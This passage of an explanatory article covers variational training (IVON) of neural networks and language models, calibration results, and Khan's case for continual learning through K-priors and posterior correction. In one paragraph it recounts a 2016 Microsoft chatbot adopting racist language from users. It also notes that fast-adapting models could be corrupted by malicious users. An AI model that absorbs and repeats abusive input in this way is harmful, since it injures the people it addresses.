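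On six commonsense question sets, a Llama model with 3 billion parameters averaged 80.8% accuracy with the mean weights, compared with 79.5% for AdamW. Its expected calibration error (ECE) fell from 0.187 to 0.133, and to 0.101 with ten weight samples. Two other Bayesian methods were better calibrated but less accurate. BLoB, which also learns a variance during training, reached an ECE of 0.054 and 78.4% accuracy with sampling. A Laplace approximation reached 0.082 and 79.2%.

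Cong and colleagues also used the posterior to choose between answers, with a decoding method that Daheim, Möllenhoff and two co-authors had presented earlier in 2025. The method draws several models from the posterior, generates answers from each, and keeps the answer that agrees best with the rest. For a mathematics problem, this is a majority vote on the final number. On GSM8k, a set of school-level word problems, a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 66.9% with AdamW, 68.3% with IVON's mean and 68.7% with draws from the posterior. All three used 32 answers per problem, so 1.4 points of the gain came from the training method and 0.4 from the posterior. Results on Python code generation were mixed.

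Fully finetuned models show smaller differences. In the 2024 experiments IVON usually beat AdamW on DeBERTa, a 440-million-parameter language model, but the model's developers had published AdamW scores that matched or exceeded IVON's on all eight tasks. Shen and colleagues could not reproduce those scores.

The largest models so far come from reinforcement learning, where the weight noise adds variety to the answers. In GRPO, a standard method, a model writes a group of answers to each problem, a program checks them, and training favours those that score above the group's average. If every answer is wrong, the model has nothing to learn from. Engineers often raise the sampling temperature to get more varied answers, but this only flattens the probabilities and leaves the same word ranked first. Changing the weights can also change which word the model ranks first.

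In *Parameter Exploration for RLVR via Variational Learning*, Venkatkrishna, Daheim and Gurevych (2026) divided each group of 16 answers among four models drawn from IVON's posterior. Daheim and Gurevych helped develop IVON, but none of the three is at RIKEN. With this method, Olmo-3 7B averaged 44.0 on six mathematics benchmarks, compared with 43.0 with standard GRPO, and Qwen2.5-Math-7B averaged 46.9, compared with 45.4. The Olmo gain is only about 1.5 times its standard error, although the researchers report that it held up across three seeds. Training took about 1.5 times as long in wall-clock time.

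It's less clear how Bayesian this is. The usual choice of λ is the number of training problems, which was about 17,000 for Olmo, but the Olmo runs used a billion. That makes the noise roughly 240 times smaller. With λ at 100 million, training collapsed and the score was zero. But with fixed noise of the same overall size in place of the learned noise, the method did worse than GRPO, so learning the variances does seem to contribute something.

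### Tests by other groups

Most of this evidence comes from people who built IVON or worked with those who did. Four other groups have tried it on different problems. Abdennadher and Garner trained spiking networks, whose units communicate in brief pulses, to recognise spoken words (*Practical Bayesian Inference for Speech SNNs*, 2026). Mohan and Scaife sorted telescope images into two classes (*Natural gradient descent for improving variational inference based classification of radio galaxies*, 2025). Willow, Park and colleagues predicted energies and forces in boron nitride (*Bayesian E(3)-Equivariant Interatomic Potential with Iterative Restratification of Many-body Message Passing*, 2025). Fadel, Roy and colleagues used standard image sets in *VIKING* (2025), which proposes a rival method of the same name.

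| Task | Compared with | Accuracy or error (IVON first) | Uncertainty (IVON first) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spoken commands | Adam | 79.9% v 77.0% correct | ECE 0.013 v 0.022 |
| Radio galaxies | Hamiltonian Monte Carlo | 3.1% v 4.2% error | Calibration error 8.4 v 14.8 |
| Boron nitride (liquid) | Ensemble of ten networks | Energy error 0.97 v 0.14 | Both separated unfamiliar solid phases perfectly |
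| CIFAR-10 | VIKING | 83.5% v 87.7% correct | ECE 0.086 v 0.041 |
| Imagenette | VIKING | 87.6% v 88.7% correct | ECE 0.069 v 0.077 |

The speech result is encouraging, though the two training setups also differed in batch size and dropout. Abdennadher and Garner had to freeze the batch-normalization statistics to keep training stable, which fits the weakness IVON's developers had reported.

On radio galaxies, IVON trained in 25 minutes, compared with seven days for Hamiltonian Monte Carlo. IVON had the best calibration of the methods compared, and it flagged optical photographs of galaxies as unfamiliar. But it could not reliably flag radio images from a different telescope, which Hamiltonian Monte Carlo detected better than any other method. Mohan and Scaife also found that the results were sensitive to the starting curvature, and they got the best results by setting λ to ten times the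 number of training examples. In Bayesian terms, this counts every example ten times. Such "cold" posteriors are common in deep learning, but they weaken the claim that the variances reflect the uncertainty justified by the data.

In the boron nitride test, by contrast, IVON detected solid phases as well as the ensemble did after both had trained only on liquid ones, but its energy predictions were the worst of the methods tested. Neither good calibration nor good accuracy guarantees that a model will detect unfamiliar data, so all three need to be tested separately.

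Fadel and colleagues make a more basic criticism of IVON, which they found gave nearly the same variance to every weight of a CIFAR-10 network. In a toy problem with ten data points, they judged its samples "uninformative" about where the model lacked data. They blame the assumption that weights vary independently, a known weakness of Gaussians with one variance per weight. Their method, VIKING, separates directions in weight space that change the predictions on the training data from those that don't, but it requires more computation.

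Their interest in a rival method and IVON's sensitivity to settings are reasons for some caution. Shen and colleagues had also shown good uncertainty between data points in a toy problem of their own. But Venkatkrishna and colleagues, who have no reason to disparage IVON, saw something similar. After their initial finetuning, more than 92% of the curvature values were still within 10% of their starting constant. They suggest this phase was too short. If so, some IVON posteriors may reflect the starting value more than the data.

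### What calibration gives a user

In a 2024 position paper, Khan, Theodore Papamarkou and more than twenty other researchers argued that deep learning research had focused on accuracy and neglected uncertainty, continual learning and scientific data, where Bayesian deep learning has advantages. One objection is that engineers can already correct overconfidence with temperature scaling, which divides a trained network's raw outputs by a single number chosen on held-out data and requires almost no extra computation.

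For calibration alone, temperature scaling can do about as well as a Bayesian method. When Wieczorek and colleagues applied it to the mean weights of an IVON network on ImageNet, the expected calibration error fell from 0.035 to 0.013. Their one-pass Bayesian method reached 0.014.

The one-pass Bayesian method was better than temperature scaling at deciding when not to answer. The comparison used the share of questions a model could answer while keeping its error rate at 0.5%. On CIFAR-100, an IVON-trained network using only its mean weights could answer 39%. Temperature scaling improved calibration but did not raise this share, which was 37%, because it lowers all the confidence levels together and hardly changes their order. The one-pass method raised it to 45%. On ImageNet, its advantage over temperature scaling was much smaller, 10.8% against 10.2%.

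Calibrated confidence lets a user estimate how many answers will be wrong, which helps in deciding how much checking to do, but it doesn't show which answers are wrong. As with the rain forecaster, a useless model can have a low ECE. The CIFAR-10 network that failed to train had an ECE of 0.003, the lowest in its series.

A calibration score also applies only to data like those used to measure it. An astronomer who relied on the radio-galaxy model's good score would have had little warning that its confidence levels might not hold for a new telescope, and would need labelled images from that telescope to check them.

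## Continual learning and the case for AI that adapts like people

A model trained on images from one telescope should learn from a new telescope's images without losing what it learned from the first. Khan has argued since at least 2019 that AI should adapt this way, as people do, and in 2024 he gave a keynote at the Conference on Lifelong Learning Agents.

### The argument from infants

Khan opened his NeurIPS 2019 tutorial, *Deep Learning with Bayesian Principles*, with the example of a child at three ages. The child was still learning at 6 months, had "converged" (an engineering term for a finished training run) at 12 months, and could transfer its skills at 14 months.

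Khan contrasts deep learning, which takes in a large amount of data at once and treats the world as fixed, with people, who learn throughout their lives from small pieces of data in a changing world. Bayes' rule can absorb data piece by piece, but not at the scale of large models, so Khan wants to combine it with deep learning. In a 2021 seminar, he called Bayesian principles "indispensable" if AI is to match the efficiency of human learning.

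The child shows that quick adaptation is possible, but not that it depends on anything like Bayes' rule, so "indispensable" is too strong. It's also debatable whether infants learn from little data, since they practise for months with brains that evolution has already shaped. The comparison is common in the field, and the survey *The Bayesian Approach to Continual Learning* (2025) also draws analogies with developmental psychology.

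AI can also adapt too quickly. *The Bayesian Learning Rule for Adaptive AI* (Khan, 2022) gives the example of a Microsoft chatbot that picked up racist language from its users in 2016. A good system has to keep useful old knowledge while it learns.

In *Knowledge Adaptation as Posterior Correction*, Khan (2025) applied the argument to large language models. He wrote that they lack "the adaptivity of toddlers" because people can't teach them new things just by talking to them. He also argued that quick adaptation would improve safety, because developers have no simple way to fix harmful behaviour and the most trusted remedy, full retraining, is too expensive for everyday mistakes.

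Taken literally, the toddler claim is wrong, because language models can pick up a new task from instructions or examples in a conversation (in-context learning). Many AI agents also save notes and reread them in later sessions. Neither method changes the model's weights, however. An agent can't use a lesson if it fails to find the right note, and rereading notes takes computation every time. But people can read and delete notes, and a new note doesn't overwrite an old skill. Khan's case is stronger as a claim about lasting changes to the model's weights.

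Similarly, quick adaptation makes a system safer only if someone controls what it learns from and tests it again after it changes. If developers can correct a model quickly, malicious users might also corrupt it quickly, as happened to the chatbot.

The practical demand for continual learning is also in some doubt. *Understanding Approximation for Bayesian Inference in Neural Networks* (2022) notes that real robots rarely receive data in the clearly separated batches that researchers use in experiments. It gives privacy law as one case where the need is clearer, because a company may have to delete its data but be allowed to keep a model trained on them.

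### Preserving predictions at a few examples

Many methods for preventing forgetting penalise changes to the weights, with larger penalties for weights that mattered to earlier tasks. In variational continual learning, for example, the penalty depends on the precision of the old posterior.

In *Continual Deep Learning by Functional Regularisation of Memorable Past* (2020), Pan, Swaroop and colleagues objected that the exact values of the weights don't really matter. Different weights can give the same predictions, as with the two multiplied weights earlier, but a weight penalty would still discourage moving from one setting to the other. It's better to penalise changes in the network's outputs. Doing this for every past input would require all the old data, so their method, FROMP, keeps only a few "memorable" examples from each task.

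FROMP ranks examples by the second derivative of the loss with respect to the network's output. With two classes, this is p(1 − p), where p is the predicted probability of one class. The score is 0.25 at p = 0.5 but about 0.01 at p = 0.99. The method therefore keeps examples near the decision boundary, where a small change in the network could alter the predicted class.

It then fits a Gaussian posterior around the trained weights and converts this posterior into a Gaussian process, which is a probability distribution over the network's outputs. While the network learns the next task, FROMP penalises departures from the old outputs at the memorable examples. The penalty is greater where the old outputs were more certain, and it accounts for correlations between examples. Ranking the examples takes little compute because it needs only a forward pass through the network. But the method requires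 known boundaries between tasks, and it has to store real data, which privacy rules may forbid.

### Rebuilding the old gradient

Gradient descent uses old data only through the gradient of their loss, so a substitute that reproduces this gradient can fully replace the data. Khan and Swaroop (2021) built such a substitute, the K-prior, in *Knowledge-Adaptation Priors*. It combines a penalty for moving away from the old weights with a penalty for changing the old predictions at stored inputs.

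They proved that the K-prior recovers the old gradient exactly for generalised linear models, such as logistic regression, if the memory contains every past input, even without the labels. The gradient of the old objective is zero at the old solution, so the old model's predictions can replace the labels without changing the gradient.

When a smaller memory leaves out some inputs, the error in the gradient is the sum of each omitted input's features multiplied by the change in its prediction. Leaving out an input therefore does no harm as long as its prediction stays the same. The stored inputs also don't have to be real examples, which later made much smaller memories possible.

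The same approach can remove data, change the regularizer or move knowledge into a different architecture. On USPS, a set of handwritten digits, Khan and Swaroop's neural networks performed nearly as well as fully retrained ones while using 2–5% of the past data. They also did better than networks that only replayed the same stored examples.

Results on ImageNet were further from those of full retraining. In 2023, Daxberger, Swaroop and colleagues combined prediction matching with a weight penalty and replay. They reached about 76% accuracy with 7.5% of the past data, according to Khan, compared with 87% for training on all the data at once.

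### Posterior correction

Khan's 2025 paper extends K-priors to other kinds of posterior. If q_old is only an approximate posterior, using it as the prior for new data gives a different answer from full retraining. Khan showed that one extra term removes the difference:

q_new = argmin_q { E_q[ ℓ_new ] + KL( q ‖ q_old ) + Σ_i E_q[ ℓ_i − ℓ̂_i ] }

The first term is the loss on the new data, and the second keeps q close to the old posterior. The third is the correction, where ℓ_i is an old loss and ℓ̂_i is the simplified version of it that q_old contains. The sum includes the prior, which counts as another loss.

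The derivation starts from the objective for full retraining, which contains the new loss, all the old losses and the KL divergence from the original prior. The Bayesian learning rule implies that an optimal q_old is a product of factors exp(−ℓ̂_i), one for each old loss and one for the prior, where ℓ̂_i is a simplified version of ℓ_i. Replacing the original prior with q_old therefore counts the old data twice, once through the actual losses and once through the simplified ones. Subtracting the simplified losses removes the double counting and leaves the mismatch ℓ_i − ℓ̂_i.

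A model with one parameter, θ, illustrates the effect. The prior contributes a loss of ½θ² and the old data contribute ½·3(θ − 4)². Their sum is smallest at θ = 3, which is the old answer. New data then arrive with loss ½·4(θ − 5)².

| Method | What it minimises | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Full retraining | ½θ² + ½·3(θ − 4)² + ½·4(θ − 5)² | 4 |
| Old posterior with precision 1, no correction | ½·4(θ − 5)² + ½(θ − 3)² | 4.6 |
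| Old posterior with precision 1, corrected | ½·4(θ − 5)² + ½(θ − 3)² + ½·3(θ − 3)² | 4 |
| Old posterior with precision 4 | ½·4(θ − 5)² + ½·4(θ − 3)² | 4 |

The answer of 4.6 is an example of forgetting. A precision of 1 gives the old answer a fifth of the total weight instead of the half it should have. The loss on the old data is 0.54, while full retraining reduces it to zero.

A Gaussian with a fixed precision can represent an old loss only by a straight line. At θ = 3 the old loss has slope −3, so the line is −3θ. Subtracting this from the old loss, ½·3(θ − 4)², leaves ½·3(θ − 3)² plus a constant, which is the correction in the table. With the right precision, 4, the old posterior already contains the curvature and needs no correction.

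This is why Khan expects better uncertainty estimates to make adaptation quicker. IVON provides a precision for every weight with little extra computation, but the precisions have to reflect the old data. The nearly constant curvature values that Venkatkrishna and colleagues found after their initial finetuning would protect important and unimportant weights almost equally.

Neural networks add another difficulty because their outputs don't change linearly with the weights. For a posterior with fixed precision, Khan splits the correction into two parts: the change in predictions, and the old model's error on an example multiplied by the network's departure from a linear approximation. If the old model predicted an example well, the second part is small, so matching the old prediction is enough. It is better to keep examples with large errors, along with their labels, and replay them.

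The formula alone doesn't make adaptation computationally efficient, because computing the correction exactly generally requires all the old losses, and therefore all the old data. It is useful for showing what a method that uses less computation leaves out. Khan's paper has no benchmark experiments and doesn't explain how a system should decide what to remember.

### Removing data, merging models and training across sites

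Influence estimation predicts how a model would change if some of its training data were removed. If the one-parameter model has reached θ = 4, removing the newest data would change θ to exactly 3. TracIn, a simple method that ignores the correction, adds the gradient of the removed loss, −4, and gets 4 − 4 = 0. The older influence-function method approximates the correction with the curvature of the remaining losses, which is 4. It divides the gradient by this curvature and gets 4 − 4/4 = 3.

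Model merging combines models that engineers have finetuned separately. Task arithmetic, a popular method, adds up the changes that finetuning made to the original weights. In the example, finetuning separately on the two data sets from θ = 0 gives 3 and 4. Adding both changes gives 7, far from the 4 that joint training would find. Engineers usually scale the changes down to limit this problem. Khan shows that task arithmetic ignores every correction. Approximating the corrections with Hessians gives more weight to changes that the data determine closely, and in the example this gives (4 × 3 + 5 × 4) / 8 = 4. Nico Daheim and colleagues had already derived this weighted method in 2024 by matching gradients.

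In federated learning, several sites, such as hospitals with patient records, train a joint model without sharing their data. Each site sends a simplified version of its loss to a server, receives the combined posterior and updates its contribution. If this process converges, the mismatch disappears and the result is the same as for joint variational training. Federated learning can reach this perfect correction because the sites keep their data and can use them again, which a continual learner often can't do.

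Khan's formula mostly explains existing methods, but the connections have also led to some new ones. Swaroop, Khan and Doshi-Velez found a line-by-line correspondence between a variational method for federated learning and ADMM, a standard optimization method. They used it to derive two extensions of ADMM, according to RIKEN.

### Compact memory

The best experimental evidence for this approach comes from a simpler problem than training a whole network. In *Compact Memory for Continual Logistic Regression*, Jung, Lee and colleagues (2025) used a frozen, pre-trained network to turn images into features, and trained only a final classification layer on those features.

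Khan and Swaroop had shown that, in theory, a perfect memory for logistic regression needs only as many vectors as there are independent directions in the features, however many examples there are. But finding the right weights for those vectors required all the past data. Jung and colleagues settled for an approximation that needs only the current task and the existing memory:

1. Train the classifier on the new task, with a K-prior built from the existing memory.
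2. Measure the curvature of the new task's loss and add the curvature that the memory represents.
3. Find a new set of vectors and weights that reproduces this total as closely as possible, using a form of principal component analysis.

The resulting vectors summarise many examples instead of copying individual ones. The main test divided ImageNet's 1.28 million training images into ten tasks of 100 classes each.

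| Method | Memory, as a share of the data | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Replay of random examples | 0.3% | 30% |
| Compact memory | 0.3% | 60% |
| Compact memory | 2% | 74% |
| Training on all data at once | 100% | 77.6% |

At 0.3%, the memory holds about 3,800 vectors, and doubling replay's accuracy with so few is impressive. However, replay used randomly chosen examples, and a careful selection might have narrowed the gap. The practical saving is also small here, because the whole training set, at roughly a thousand features per image, takes up only about 5 GB. One could keep all of it and retrain the last layer. Compact memory would be more valuable if it worked for all the layers of a large network, but the present method requires the features to stay fixed.

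### When Bayesian updating still forgets

In *On Sequential Bayesian Inference for Continual Learning*, Kessler, Cobb and colleagues (2023) tested whether better posteriors would prevent forgetting. They trained a very small network on five simple classification tasks in sequence, using Hamiltonian Monte Carlo to draw samples from the posterior. They then fitted a mixture of Gaussians to the samples and used it as the prior for the next task.

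The network could learn all five tasks perfectly when trained on them together, but it forgot earlier tasks when trained on them in sequence. The much more accurate posterior gave little or no improvement over an ordinary variational one. Kessler and colleagues attribute this to the fitted mixture, which assigned too little probability to weight settings needed for later tasks.

This result counts against the hope that a somewhat better posterior will be enough, because even a tiny network was too hard to summarise. It doesn't refute Bayes' rule, since the posterior they passed on was still approximate. Khan accepts that approximations destroy the rule's ability to update step by step, and posterior correction is his answer.

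Stored examples help a great deal. In Kessler and colleagues' comparison, a network had to choose among all ten classes with no indication of which task an image came from. Methods with a memory kept 200 examples per task, or 1,000 in total.

| Method | Stored examples | Handwritten digits (MNIST) | Clothing (Fashion-MNIST) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variational continual learning | No | 33.0% | 32.8% |
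| Variational continual learning | Yes | 53.0% | 61.1% |
| FROMP | Yes | 84.4% | 68.5% |
| ProtoCL | Yes | 93.7% | 82.7% |

Results for variational learning with stored examples varied widely between runs. On the harder CIFAR-10, FROMP reached 48.9% and ProtoCL 55.8%, so a small memory is far from a full solution.

Kessler and colleagues' own method, ProtoCL, applies Bayes' rule only to a typical feature vector for each class and to the class frequencies, rather than learning a posterior over the network's weights. *Learning to Continually Learn with the Bayesian Principle* (2024) similarly limits Bayesian updates to a simpler statistical model. A neural network processes each example in a forward pass before the update, with no gradient descent during continual learning. Compact memory also confines learning to a simple final layer. Bayesian updating seems to work best when the part that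 adapts is small, so the harder problem of updating the features remains.

Kessler and colleagues raise a second objection, which storing past examples doesn't resolve. Suppose a model estimates a single average, and its data centre on −1 at first and on +1 later. After 110 measurements from each period, exact Bayesian updating gives an estimate near 0, which fits neither period. After 20 from the first and 200 from the second, it gives about 0.8 and has mostly forgotten the first. Retraining on all the data would give the same answers, because the model can represent only one average.

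Khan's larger argument starts from the premise that the world changes, but posterior correction aims to reproduce full retraining, which treats old data as still relevant. K-priors can remove outdated examples, but someone has to decide which ones are outdated. To adapt as people do, a system would also need to recognise when the world has changed and when an old lesson applies only in its original setting.

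### First runs on larger language models

The team has begun trying its approach on language models with billions of parameters. Khan's *継続的ベイズ推論の改善* ("Improving continual Bayesian inference") describes a project that ran from October 2025 to March 2026 and aimed to use IVON for continual learning. The team developed software and ran preliminary experiments on OLMo 2, an open language model from the Allen Institute for AI. They pre-trained the 1-billion-parameter version and mid-trained the 7-billion-parameter version. Mid-training is a later stage that continues from a pre-trained model.

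Khan's summary gives no accuracy or forgetting figures for these runs. It is still unknown whether the variances IVON learns at this scale can protect a language model's earlier knowledge, or do so better than mixing some old text into the new training data.
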